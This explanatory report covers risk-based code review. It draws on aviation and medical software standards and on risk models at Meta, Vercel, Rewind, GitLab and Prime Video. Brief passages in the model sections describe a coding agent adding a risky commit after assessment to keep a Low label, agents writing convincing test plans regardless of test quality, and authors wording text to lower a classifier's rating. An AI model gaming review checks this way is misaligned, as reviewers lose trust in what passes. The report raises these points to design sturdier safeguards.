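Under this rule, Cloudflare's engineers would have needed two reviewers to turn off their testing tool, or one if they had used the gradual rollout system. Unlike Camunda's exception for configuration changes, this rule gives authors a reason to choose the safer route.

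Path rules can't classify settings that staff or programs change outside the repository, so the system that delivers settings should enforce the stages itself, including during maintenance.

Emergencies need an exception, because two reviewers may not be available at three in the morning. The shop could let one engineer use a kill switch immediately and have a second person read the change afterwards. It should also test the switch in advance on every type of rule, using a machine that serves no customers.

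## How do aviation and medical software standards set the level of scrutiny?

The changes behind most of those outages looked minor by file path and line count, because neither shows what a failure would do. Engineers who write software for aircraft and medical devices instead start by working out the worst harm a piece of software could cause, which determines how thoroughly they have to check it.

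DO-178C for aircraft and IEC 62304 for medical devices set out how to match the level of scrutiny to the risk. Both require far more than code review, and an online shop couldn't afford to follow either in full. But the shop could add several of their rules to its review policy at little cost.

### Five levels for aircraft software

DO-178C is the main document that aviation authorities in the United States, Europe and Canada use to approve software for commercial aircraft. The level of checking comes from a safety assessment that engineers carry out before they develop the system, as LDRA, a maker of testing tools, explains. It has three steps:

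1. List what each system on the aircraft does, and ask what would happen if that function failed.
2. Put each failure in one of five categories, from "catastrophic" to "no effect".
3. Take the level, from A to E, that matches the worst category, and allocate it to the hardware and software that perform the function.

One function can fail in several ways. If a cockpit altitude display goes blank, the pilots notice and use another instrument. If it shows a believable but wrong altitude, they may fly into the ground. The software gets its level from the wrong reading, even if a blank display is much more common.

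Each level requires the developer to meet a number of objectives, such as showing that the code matches its design. Some objectives require independence, which Ansys, a maker of engineering software, defines as verification by someone who did not produce the item. The counts below come from Rapita Systems, another tool vendor.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives with independence | Code coverage required |
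| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 71 | 33 | Modified condition/decision |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 21 | Decision |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 62 | 8 | Statement |
| D | Minor: slightly more work or some inconvenience | 26 | 5 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | None |

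Level A has two more objectives than level B, but 12 more that require independence. Near the top of the scale, a higher level mostly means that someone other than the author must do more of the checking. The shop's tier 4 applies the same idea by adding a second reviewer. An agent's check of its own change would not count as independent by this standard.

### Three kinds of test coverage

Code coverage measures how much of a program the tests exercise. This fragment shows the difference between the three kinds of coverage in the table. It controls thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing and must never open in flight. The second line should contain `and`, but the programmer typed `or`.

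```
reverse = False
if on_ground or lever_pulled:
    reverse = True
set_reversers(reverse)
```

| Test | On the ground? | Lever pulled? | Correct result | Result of this code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Open | Open |
| 2 | No | No | Closed | Closed |
| 3 | Yes | No | Closed | Open |
| 4 | No | Yes | Closed | Open |

Statement coverage requires the tests to run every line. Test 1 does this on its own, and it passes. Decision coverage also requires every `if` to come out both true and false. Tests 1 and 2 achieve that, and both pass, so the fault remains undetected.

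Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For this code, that takes tests 2, 3 and 4. Only `on_ground` changes between tests 2 and 3, and only `lever_pulled` changes between tests 2 and 4. Tests 3 and 4 fail, and test 4 is the dangerous case because the reversers open in the air.

MC/DC is demanding but feasible. A decision with ten independent conditions needs at least 11 tests, whereas trying every combination would take 1,024. However, none of these measures requires a test to check the result. A team that merged changes because their tests ran every line would have missed this fault.

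### Three classes for medical software

IEC 62304 is the work of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), an amendment to the 2006 original, contains the current rules for sorting software into classes A, B and C. They depend on whether the software can contribute to a hazardous situation, in which a hazard could harm people, property or the environment:

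1. If the software can't contribute to a hazardous situation, it is class A.
2. If it can, the manufacturer considers the safeguards outside the software. If these make the risk acceptable, the software is still class A.
3. If the risk remains unacceptable, the class depends on the possible harm. Death or serious injury means class C, and a less serious injury means class B.

If software sets the rate at which a pump delivers a drug, and an overdose could kill, the software starts in class C. The manufacturer can then add a mechanical limiter that prevents a harmful rate. The pump could still stop, but if a missed dose could cause only minor injury, the software moves to class B.

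A manufacturer can't get a lower class by arguing that its software rarely fails. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, quotes the relevant rule: "The probability of a software failure shall be assumed to be 1." It adds that manufacturers tend to overlook the explanation that this assumption is only for choosing the class. The probability of harm is

P(harm) = P(software fails) × P(harm if it fails)

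and only the first factor is set to 1. The limiter lowers the second, so it can still lower the class.

This is a sensible way to choose a tier, because the possible loss is often easier to estimate than the probability of a fault (p). But it doesn't help decide whether a review is worth its cost. If p were 1, reviewing the earlier ten-line documentation fix would save an expected $680 and cost $10, so a person would have to read every typo correction. The shop should therefore choose tiers by possible harm and use its estimates of p to decide how much review each tier needs.

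The class determines how much the manufacturer has to document. The table combines the amendment with an explanation of the classes by the Johner Institute:

| Records required | Class A | Class B | Class C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requirements, tests of the whole system, release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture, checks of each unit, integration tests | No | Yes | Yes |
| Detailed design of each unit and its interfaces | No | No | Yes |

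Software that the manufacturer hasn't classified belongs to class C, so the default works like a safe list of file paths.

IEC's definition of a software item includes "control data" as well as source code, so the standard also avoids CrowdStrike's distinction between configuration data and code. Under a similar definition, the shop's settings would get the same tier as the code they control, unless something else limited the harm.

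### The draft second edition

The three classes may become two levels. According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), level I would essentially replace class A, and level II would replace classes B and C.

But level I could be harder to qualify for than class A. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), from a consultancy for drug and device companies, describes proposed criteria under which level I software can't contribute to a hazardous situation. If the final text keeps that condition, software that is now in class A only because of an external safeguard might move to level II. Class B may also survive in some form, since the Johner Institute reports that a German committee has discussed letting manufacturers keep the old B and C procedures within level II.

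Sources disagree about when the second edition of IEC 62304 will be published. Critical Software, which sells help with the standard, claims in *IEC 62304 Edition 2* that the final draft stage began in May 2026, and it expects publication in late 2026 or early 2027. The Johner Institute reported in July that the working group had dealt with almost 1,500 comments and was about to issue a second committee draft, which is a much earlier stage. It doesn't expect a final draft before 2028, and publication may slip to 2029. *Health software*, the record kept by Serbia's standards body, ISS, also shows the project at the committee-draft stage, so the later date is more believable. An earlier attempt at a second edition was withdrawn around the start of 2022, and the 2015 rules apply for now.

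### Isolation as a condition for a lower level

Most software has both dangerous and harmless parts. Under IEC 62304, a group of components gets the class of its highest-classified member unless the manufacturer documents a reason for a lower one. This resembles the rule that a change gets the highest tier of any file in it, but it applies to code that runs together, even if no one edits it together.

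To put one component in a lower class, the manufacturer has to show that it is separate enough from the others. IEC's example is running the components on different processors that share no resources. The Johner Institute also suggests looking at how closely two components depend on each other. A component that never calls another depends on it less than one that calls it or handles its errors.

External safeguards have to meet a similar test. A second program that checks the first can lower the class if it is independent and runs on its own hardware. A monitor inside the same software system can't, although it may still make the device safer. A person who checks the values before anyone acts on them also counts as an external safeguard, but the manufacturer has to show that this check works, usually by testing it with users. A software team could likewise test whether its code reviews work,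 since it is easy to overlook the reviewers' catch rate (c).

DO-178C has a similar concept called partitioning. A partitioned component must not be able to corrupt another component's code or data, or use its reserved processor time. The software that keeps the components apart must meet at least the highest software level among them, so that the most critical code isn't protected by a poorly checked barrier.

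### Classifying a logger that runs beside payment code

Suppose the shop's payment service includes a module that writes a line to a log after each payment. Engineers use the log to diagnose problems, and nothing else depends on it. If the module's only possible failure were a missing line, it would belong in tier 3 with ordinary application code.

But the logger runs in the same process as the payment code, which means that they share memory and can crash together. Moving it to a separate process changes what its faults can do:

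| Fault in the logger | In the payment process | In a separate process |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It uses up all its memory | The payment service crashes, perhaps after charging a card but before saving the order | The logger restarts and some lines are missing |
| Its disk is full or slow | The payment hangs, and the customer may try again and pay twice | The payment code drops the message and continues |
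| It alters the payment record it receives | The customer may pay the wrong amount | It alters only its own copy |
| It writes card numbers to the log | Card numbers leak | Card numbers leak |

In the first arrangement, the logger can contribute to the same losses as the payment code, so it belongs in tier 4. In the second, it could go in tier 3 if the shop also addresses the problem in the last row. A separate process doesn't solve that problem, because the payment code still sends the card numbers to the logger. The payment code should send only a payment number and a result.

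The shop also needs evidence that the separation works. An automated test could stop the logger, fill its disk and slow it down while test payments continue. Every payment should go through, and none should take noticeably longer. The policy would then read:

```
logger inside the payment process             tier 4
logger in its own process, isolation tested   tier 3
code that passes messages to the logger       tier 4
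isolation settings and their tests            tier 4
```

The last two lines follow the rule for partitions. If someone changes the messaging code so that payments wait for the logger, the logger becomes dangerous again even if its own files don't change.

Isolating the logger takes two weeks of an engineer's time, which costs $9,600 at the earlier rate of $120 an hour. If developers change the logger 60 times a year and a second reviewer costs $60 each time, moving it to tier 3 saves $3,600 a year, so the work takes nearly three years to pay for itself in review time. A better reason to isolate the logger is to limit the harm from faults that both reviewers miss.

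### Starting a modification with its impact

A component's level can change even when nobody edits its code. Suppose a developer at the shop writes a program that reads the log every night and refunds customers who paid twice. A line missing from the log now means a customer doesn't get a refund, so the logger needs more careful review than before. A path rule wouldn't raise the logger's level, because the change doesn't include any of the logger's files.

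Aviation engineers look for such effects in a change impact analysis. In *Change Impact Analysis* terms that AIA (2022), the US aerospace industry's trade association, prefers, the analysis covers the parts that someone is changing directly and any unchanged parts that the change may affect. The current guideline for developing aircraft systems, ARP4754B, requires engineers to put every element in one of four categories, according to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*. For the refund program, they might be:

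| Category | Part of the shop |
| --- | --- |
| New | The refund program |
| Modified | The schedule that starts it every night |
| Affected | The logger, because refunds now depend on it |
| Unmodified and unaffected | The product search page |

The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *AC 00-69* (2017) lists what a software impact analysis should address where applicable. The list starts with the software level, followed by the development environment, processes and tools.

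The analysis also helps determine who must approve the change. A draft circular by the FAA (2009) describes how engineers assess a design change's effect on safety and classify it as minor or major, which determines when and how closely the agency gets involved. AIA treats this classification separately from the choice of what to retest, which depends on the nature of the change. The shop could also decide on approval and testing separately. A change that renames a function in the payment code may need many tests but little discussion, while a new refund rule may need few tests but a lot of discussion.

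According to IntuitionLabs' summary of the US rules for many medical devices, a software change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission to the regulator even if it passes routine testing. Likewise, under the shop's policy, passing CI shouldn't move a change to a lower tier.

For most of the shop's changes, the analysis could be a short note in the pull request naming any other component whose behaviour depends on the edited code. An agent could draft the note from the dependency graph, but the graph wouldn't include the refund program's reliance on the log, because reading a log file isn't an import. A person who knows the system would have to add that.

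The FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) lets a company keep using processes designed for DO-178C's predecessor on new projects only if, among other conditions, it has already used them for certified software at a level at least as high as the new project's. A good record on critical software therefore supports using the same process on less critical software, but not the reverse. The shop could apply this to an AI reviewer, where a thousand correct approvals of documentation changes would be very weak evidence that it can review payment code.

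### Cost and evidence

TASKING's *DO-178C Certification* compares a flight control system with a bathroom smoke detector to illustrate that more scrutiny costs more. It is much harder to establish how many failures the extra work prevents.

Rapita Systems lists a target of at most one catastrophic failure in a billion, which in aviation means a billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take more than 300 years to fly that many hours. Developers can't test software long enough to confirm such a rate, so the objectives serve as a substitute for measuring it.

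The good safety record of airliners doesn't show how much the objectives contribute, let alone the nine that separate level A from level C, because level A software also tends to have backup hardware, experienced engineers and trained pilots who can take over. Nobody assigns similar systems to different levels at random and counts the crashes, so we can't separate these effects. The case for the objectives rests mainly on engineering judgement, which is a reasonable basis when failures kill people but doesn't prove that more review would prevent the shop's outages. The shop makes far more changes and can recover from most of its failures, so it can at least measure how often ordinary faults get through each tier.

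Some specialists doubt that fine distinctions between levels are worth making. The Johner Institute advises device makers to meet the class C requirements for everything. It argues that developers struggle to follow different rules within one system, and that debating which class applies can take more time than a lower class would save. The institute has a commercial interest because it sells compliance training and advice, but its point about debates is probably right.

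Its solution wouldn't suit the shop, because putting every change in tier 4 would exhaust the reviewers within days. The shop can avoid most of the debates by classifying each component once and reconsidering the classification only when an impact analysis finds a new dependency.

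## Can a trained model or a language model judge risk better than fixed rules?

The rules so far depend on where a file is, how long a change is, or what a component could do if it failed. A tool applies them without reading the code, so it can't distinguish a corrected comment in the payment folder from a new way of charging cards. A model can read the change and estimate how likely it is to cause harm, which is p in the earlier decision rule.

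To judge risk, some companies train a model on their own past incidents, while others give a general-purpose language model written instructions. Trained models clearly rank changes by risk better than chance. There is less evidence on prompted models, and it is less encouraging. Most of the figures come from the companies that built the systems, and none of the evaluations below compares a model with a carefully written path policy on the same changes.

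### How Meta's Diff Risk Score works

Meta built its Diff Risk Score for code freezes, periods such as Black Friday when it used to stop most changes from landing. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system in which experts listed risky paths and Meta froze every change that touched them. The lists needed constant updating and blocked harmless edits to comments.

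Meta then switched to logistic regression, a simple statistical model. It combined about a dozen facts about each change, such as the number of files and whether any of them had been involved in an incident before. But it couldn't read the code, so Meta trained a language model to do that:

1. Start with a model that has already learned from Meta's code and past changes.
2. Label each past change 1 if it caused a production incident and 0 if it didn't. The training data had 855,282 changes, of which 1,981 had caused incidents.
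3. Resample the data so that it contains five harmless changes for every harmful one.
4. Give the model each change's title, test plan and edited lines, and train it to produce the label as the next piece of text.
5. For a new change, read off the probabilities that the model assigns to the labels 1 and 0. These give the risk score.

The score isn't the actual chance of an incident. After step 3, one in six training changes was harmful, compared with about one in 600 in real use. Even if the model's probabilities were perfect for the training mix, a score of 50% would mean a real chance of only about 0.8%:

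real odds = odds from the score × (real base odds ÷ training base odds) = 1 × (0.0017 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 0.0085

Ranking changes by score is still useful, so Meta sets its thresholds by percentile. Adams and colleagues explain that P5 admits the 5% of changes with the lowest scores, and P50 admits the lower half. RADAR, Meta's system for landing low-risk changes, uses P5 by default for changes written by people and P50 for runbooks with a good safety record. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, describes a warning for changes above the 95th percentile.

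A percentile ranks a change against other changes, so it can stay the same when overall risk rises. If every change became twice as dangerous, a team that recalculated its ranking from recent changes would approve as many as before and have twice as many incidents.

### What flagging 10% of changes leaves behind

Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. They offer no data for this figure, so it is best read as an illustration of what the score is for. Suppose 10,000 changes include 50 that will cause an incident:

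| Group | Changes | Changes that cause an incident | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 1,000 | 30 | 3.0% |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 20 | 0.22% |
| All | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |

A flagged change is 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, so reviewers with limited time should start with the flagged group. But 97% of flagged changes don't cause an incident, and unflagged changes cause 40% of the incidents. Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge such a model, because a tool that called every change safe would catch no incidents and still be 99.5% accurate, compared with 90.1% for this model.

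Reviewing a change with a low score can still be worthwhile. If half an hour of review costs $60 and catches half of the faults, reviewing an unflagged change is worth the cost when an incident would cost more than $54,000. The authentication change in the earlier example could cause a loss of $500,000, so a person should review it whatever its score.

We also can't tell from the example how safe the safest half is. All 20 missed changes could be among the 4,000 in the middle, with none in the safest 5,000. If they were spread evenly over the unflagged changes, about 11 would be in the safest half. A team that wants to approve half of its changes automatically has to measure the incident rate at that threshold.

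Abreu and colleagues did measure it. They tested the models on 181,052 changes from July to October 2023, all later than the training data, with 305 incidents among them:

| Riskiest share flagged | Incidents caught by logistic regression | Incidents caught by the trained language model | Incidents the language model missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | 225 |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | 176 |
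| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | 35 |

When flagging 10% of changes, the language model caught four times as many incidents as random flagging would have, but still well short of 60%. Meta may have improved it since. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer model with 70 billion parameters, but still cites the earlier capture rate of "over 40%".

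The bottom row matters most for automatic approval. The safest half contained 35 incidents, about one for every 2,600 changes, which is roughly a quarter of the average rate. A company that merged 10,000 such changes a week could still expect about four incidents a week from them.

Logistic regression did almost as well at this threshold, missing about 12 more incidents in three months. The language model's main advantage is in finding the most dangerous changes. Logistic regression, which is cheaper, may be good enough for deciding which half of the changes could get a lighter review.

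Most teams couldn't train either one on their own data. If the online shop merged 1,000 changes a month and 0.2% of them caused an incident, it would need more than 80 years to collect as many examples as Meta had.

### Showing engineers where the risk is

A score alone gives a reviewer little to act on, so Liu and colleagues highlighted the parts of a change that most influenced the model, as measured by its attention weights (numbers that control how much each piece of the input affects the output). They tested this on changes where experts had marked the lines that caused an outage. The two blocks of edited code with the highest weights included a marked line in 53.85% of cases and made up 26.28% of the change on average.

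Engineers gave 55 pieces of feedback on the tool, and 48 were negative, although people annoyed by a tool may be more likely to respond. Some complained that it highlighted boilerplate. A heavily weighted line may also be one that lowered the model's risk estimate. The tool is designed to exclude test files because they rarely cause outages directly, so it would probably not point a reviewer to a weakened test.

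### Vercel's prompted classifier

Vercel avoids the need for training data by giving Gemini, Google's language model, instructions for labelling changes. Gemini receives the edited lines, title and description of each pull request, and returns four things in a fixed order:

1. Exact quotes from the change.
2. A rationale.
3. A summary of what changed.
4. The label, HIGH or LOW.

The order of the quotes and the label matters because a language model writes its answer from beginning to end. Quotes written before the label can influence it, whereas a rationale written afterward would only justify a decision the model had already made. Quoting also makes mistakes easier to check, but it doesn't prevent them, because the model can quote a harmless line accurately and miss a dangerous one.

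Besides the CODEOWNERS rule described earlier, one other fixed rule overrides the model and rates any change to 100 or more files HIGH. Each assessment costs about five cents.

Vercel reports that the classifier labels 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes HIGH, compared with 0.2% of styling changes, so it clearly distinguishes between these kinds of work. The 92% figure doesn't show what share of dangerous security changes it catches. The 8% of security changes not labeled HIGH probably include some harmless edits, such as corrected comments, and some dangerous changes rated too low, but Vercel doesn't report how many there are of each.

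It also doesn't explain how it sorted changes into categories. If it relied on the same model, a security change that the model failed to recognise might not appear in the security figures.

The repository gets over 400 pull requests a week. If 5% of them (about 20) concerned security, the classifier would label one or two of those LOW each week. These could merge without a human reviewer unless a fixed rule caught them.

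Engineers can report a wrong label through a link marked "Incorrect?", and Vercel adds confirmed mistakes to its tests. But as with path lists, authors have more reason to complain about a needless review than about a missing one, so a team that collected only these reports could gradually make its classifier too lenient.

### When the model finds nothing wrong

Vercel tunes its classifier to err towards rating changes HIGH, but the classifier still defaults to LOW when it finds no evidence of risk. These choices are compatible when the danger is visible in the edited lines. For example, if an edit contains a suspicious permission check, the tuning should push the classifier towards HIGH.

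They conflict when the danger lies outside the change. A model may rate the earlier twelve-line index migration as routine if it isn't given the table's size, 50 million rows. CrowdStrike's faulty detection rule looked valid to anyone who hadn't counted the inputs in another program. A model that reads only the change may find no evidence of risk in either case, so the preference for false highs would not affect its rating.

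By contrast, Meta's AI reviewer accepts a change only if every part fits a listed safe category, its confidence is at least 8 out of 10, and it finds no sign of risk, according to Adams and colleagues. Like a safe list of file paths, it sends anything unfamiliar to a person. Reviewers will see more harmless changes as a result, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff for application code. Vercel's default is probably fine for colours and page layout.

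Vercel already sends a change to a human if the model returns an invalid answer. With a third label, such as "unsure", the model could also send a change to a human when it lacks information.

### Rewind separates findings from decisions

At Rewind, the language models don't make the final decision. North describes more than a dozen AI reviewers that each look for one type of problem, such as a risky database migration or a leak between customers' accounts. They report findings with a severity and a confidence score. An ordinary program then applies fixed rules to those findings, which in simplified form are:

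| Situation | Decision |
| --- | --- |
| A protected path, a change above the size limit, or a request for a human | A human must review the change |
| An AI reviewer reports a substantive problem | The author fixes it and the AI reviews the change again |
| Low risk, with no substantive problem | The AI's approval is enough |

This program is only a few hundred lines long, and the same findings always lead to the same decision. Engineers can therefore test that a change to stored passwords is never approved by the AI alone, even if every AI reviewer reports that it is safe. If a model both read the code and made the decision in a single prompt, they could only measure how often the rule held.

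If a fault is outside the protected paths and every AI reviewer misses it, the program will approve it. The quality of the protected-path list therefore matters as much as the quality of the models. Rewind had an AI propose a list for each repository, and people then checked every list, removed paths that didn't fit and added any the AI had missed.

North reports that when humans also reviewed changes the AI had approved, they agreed with it about 99% of the time. This figure covers only the first two weeks, and it is weaker evidence than it sounds. If human reviewers approve 98% of small changes regardless of quality, they would also approve 98% of the small changes that a tool approved at random. A high agreement rate shows that the AI rarely approves changes people would reject, but not that the AI or the reviewers would notice a subtle fault.

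### GitLab shows the risk before acting on it

GitLab plans to start more cautiously. *MR Risk Assessment for Duo Code Review* describes a system that gives each merge request (GitLab's term for a pull request) a risk level of Low, Medium, High or Critical, along with a reason and a confidence level. No decisions would depend on the result at this stage. GitLab argues that a team can't safely route changes by risk until it has a risk judgment that reviewers trust.

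A weighted score determines the level, subject to minimums for sensitive areas:

final level = max(level from the score, minimum for the area)

Changes that touch authentication, database migrations or infrastructure are always rated at least High, and those that touch payments or cryptography are always Critical. A three-line edit to login code would therefore be High even if its score put it at Low. The shop's rules for size and fan-out also override a lower score.

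GitLab assesses a merge request's risk only once, when the author opens it or marks it ready for review. If the author then adds commits, a notice shows that the assessment is out of date, but the system doesn't repeat it. This is fine while the risk level only provides information. But if a Low level allowed a merge without review, an agent could add a risky commit after the assessment and keep the Low level. This part of the plan would have to change before the level could control anything.

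Reviewers may also read a change less carefully once they know its risk level is Low. GitLab's *MR Risk Assessment* describes a first stage in shadow mode. If a team also hid the levels from reviewers during such a stage, it could compare the levels with what reviewers found on their own.

### A test at Prime Video

The closest thing to an independent check of these approaches comes from Amazon's video service. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) compared a trained model with a prompted one on 2,980 changes, 149 of which had caused incidents. The researchers were testing their own framework, but they had no stake in Meta's or Vercel's.

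The trained model, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees. It used 28 measurements of each change, such as how deeply the code was nested and how many style rules it broke. A language model extracted many of these measurements but didn't make the final judgment, a division of work similar to Rewind's. For comparison, Kurup and colleagues also gave a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, six examples and had it classify the changes directly.

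The counts below are approximate and calculated from the published rates. The last column assumes that each model would have the same error rates on the earlier 10,000 changes, of which 50 cause an incident.

| Model | Changes flagged | Risky changes caught | False highs | Share of flags that would be correct in the earlier example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XGBoost | 127 | 117 of 149 | 9 | 54% |
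| Sonnet 4.5 | 740 | 116 of 149 | 620 | 1.7% |

The two models caught almost the same number of risky changes, but the prompted one flagged nearly six times as many changes overall. It flagged a quarter of all changes, which is still better than reviewing everything. Its flags would make poor warnings, though, because engineers would soon learn to ignore them.

The trained model's results look almost too good, and there are several reasons to doubt that they would hold up in use:

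- The 149 risky changes are a small sample.
- Kurup and colleagues divided the data at random instead of by date, so the model could learn from later changes and then classify earlier ones.
- The risky changes came from the 40 software packages with the most such changes. The model may partly have learned to recognise those packages.
- Prime Video hadn't yet tried the model on live changes.

The prompted model's results may be out of date. Sonnet 4.5 caught 78% of risky changes, compared with 62% for the older Sonnet 3.7, and raised slightly fewer false alarms for each correct flag. Newer models may well do better, and Vercel's instructions may be better than the ones in this test.

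The study also supports the earlier doubts about size. The trained model performed no worse without the measures of how much code had changed, but clearly worse without the measures of the code's structure and complexity.

### What past incidents can't teach a model

A trained model can learn only from harm that a company has recorded and traced to a change. Meta has unusually good data because experts review each incident and identify its trigger. Even so, a change that introduces a security hole is labeled 0 if nobody has exploited the hole. A change that introduces a latent fault like Google's may also be labeled 0 if the experts trace the incident to the later change that triggered it. Meta reported in 2025 that it was building separate models for configuration changes, which it describes as another large source of incidents.

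The labels also give every incident the same weight, so the score estimates how likely an incident is but not how large the loss would be. The shop would still need its path rules to identify the code where a rare fault could cause a very large loss.

A trained model can also underestimate the risk of skipping review, because people normally reviewed the past changes in its training data before they landed. Suppose 1% of changes to refund code contain a harmful fault and reviewers catch 68% of those faults. The training data will then show a fault rate of only 0.32%. If the team skips review because of that low rate, the actual rate will be 1%, about three times what the model predicted.

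Coding agents may also make the old signals less reliable. Meta's tool, for example, treats a very short test plan as a warning sign, but an agent can write a long, convincing test plan for every change, whether or not the tests are any good. An author's number of past changes is also less informative if an agent wrote most of them. The training data that Abreu and colleagues used ends in 2023, and they warn that the models may need regular retraining.

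Kurup and colleagues argue that their measurements still apply to AI-written code because the measurements describe the change, not who wrote it. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't test whether complex code from an agent is as risky as equally complex code from a person.

Prompted classifiers can drift as well, because the underlying model and the codebase both change. Rewind lets engineers switch off noisy types of findings, but each exception expires after 90 days unless someone justifies it again. The expiry takes little effort and helps prevent a type of finding from staying off permanently because it was noisy for a while.

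Whoever writes a change also writes the text that the classifier reads, and can word it to get a lower risk label. This is another reason to let fixed rules override the model.

### Adding a model to the shop's policy

The shop can benefit from a model without trusting it very much. It could add these lines to its policy:

```
model finds a specific risk              raise the tier by one
tier 4 path                              model can't lower the tier
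tier 3, every part in a safe category    tier 2, but only after a trial
model is unsure or fails                 keep the tier from the fixed rules
new commit after the assessment          assess again
```

The first line could catch an edit to `money.js` whose danger isn't clear from the file path. It can only add reviewers, so it saves no reviewing time. The third line is the only one that saves time and the only one that can create a false low. The shop should therefore limit that line to a short list of safe categories, such as edits that change only comments, and run the model in shadow mode before letting it lower any tiers.

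## Should a change be reviewed harder because an agent wrote it?

The shop's policy treats changes by people and agents alike. Some engineers would keep it that way, because a mistake in the payment code does the same damage whoever wrote it. Others argue that if agents make more mistakes than people, or different ones, reviewers should take into account who wrote the change.

In the decision rule p × L × c > R, who wrote a change can affect the probability of a fault (p) but not the possible loss (L). If an agent's changes were twice as likely as a person's to contain a harmful fault, review would become worthwhile for the ordinary feature in the earlier example, but the answers for the documentation fix and the authentication change would stay the same. Authorship therefore matters most when the decision is already close.

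The two sides disagree less in practice than they seem to. At Rewind, authorship affects who merges a change but not how deeply anyone reviews it. An agent's change gets its risk label the same way as anyone else's, from what the AI reviewers find in it, but North adds that a person must click the merge button and become accountable for the change.

GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* gives reasons to consider authorship when deciding how closely to review a change. It warns that agents don't know a team's past incidents, duplicate existing functions, and produce code that passes every test but is wrong, for example because a permission check is missing on a path the tests never reach. Yet the guide tells reviewers to set their depth of review by whether the task is narrow or complex, as they would for a person's change.

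### The dispute over Amazon

In March 2026, Amazon seemed to have adopted a review rule based on authorship. The Financial Times had seen a briefing note for a March 10 meeting of Amazon's retail engineers. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one of several factors. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reportedly wrote that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeated the rule as fact.

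Amazon told Fortune that it required no such sign-off, that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. In its own statement, Amazon says an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also calls the cause "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. It seems to mean that its systems should have contained the engineer's mistake, wherever the advice came from.

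Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relays another Financial Times claim, that the reference to AI disappeared from the note before the meeting. An outsider can't tell whether someone corrected an error or removed an embarrassing finding. Amazon sells AI coding tools, so it has a reason to defend them. Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* accuses the company of working harder to protect AI's reputation than its own engineers'.

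Later reports describe a different rule. NDTV, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, reports that Amazon began a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 "Tier-1" systems, requiring engineers to get two people to review each change and to document the change in an approval tool. Those systems include ordering and payments, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. The reset depended on what a change could break and apparently covered changes by people as well as agents, so it is compatible with Amazon's denial that it had introduced new approvals for engineers who use AI.

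A rule about AI-written code probably wouldn't have prevented Amazon's outages. NDTV reports that the larger outage, on March 5, followed a change that skipped the formal approval process, and that Amazon lost 6.3 million orders. Amazon's AI assistant, Q, contributed to the March 2 outage, in which the company lost 120,000 orders. If that was the incident with the outdated wiki, a person acted on an AI's advice, so the rule would not have applied.

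Amazon had a similar dispute with the Financial Times in February, over a 13-hour interruption to one of its cloud systems in December 2025. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* reports that the newspaper's sources linked the interruption to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to the statement quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*, Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, a problem it said could occur with any developer tool, and introduced mandatory peer review for production access. Again, the new safeguard depended on what someone could access rather than on whether they used AI.

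*Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon has since revised its guidelines for software engineers to stress results for customers over how much AI they use. In the guidelines, Amazon also asks employees to recognise when AI doesn't help, according to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026). This may discourage people from submitting agents' changes just to show that they use AI.

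### Agents' pull requests in open-source projects

Amazon claimed in February that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools, according to Futurism's *Internal Saboteur*. Much of the public research on the question uses AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 GitHub pull requests by five coding agents. Researchers mostly study a subset of 33,596 from projects with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity.

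*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises research that found maintainers accept agents' pull requests less often than people's in the same popular projects. It also cites a fairer comparison by Watanabe and colleagues, who found that maintainers merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than the same developers' own pull requests to the same projects. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) counted 4,274 rejections among 11,048 closed agent pull requests (39%) in projects with at least 500 stars. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports a 46% rejection rate for bug fixes by four of the agents.

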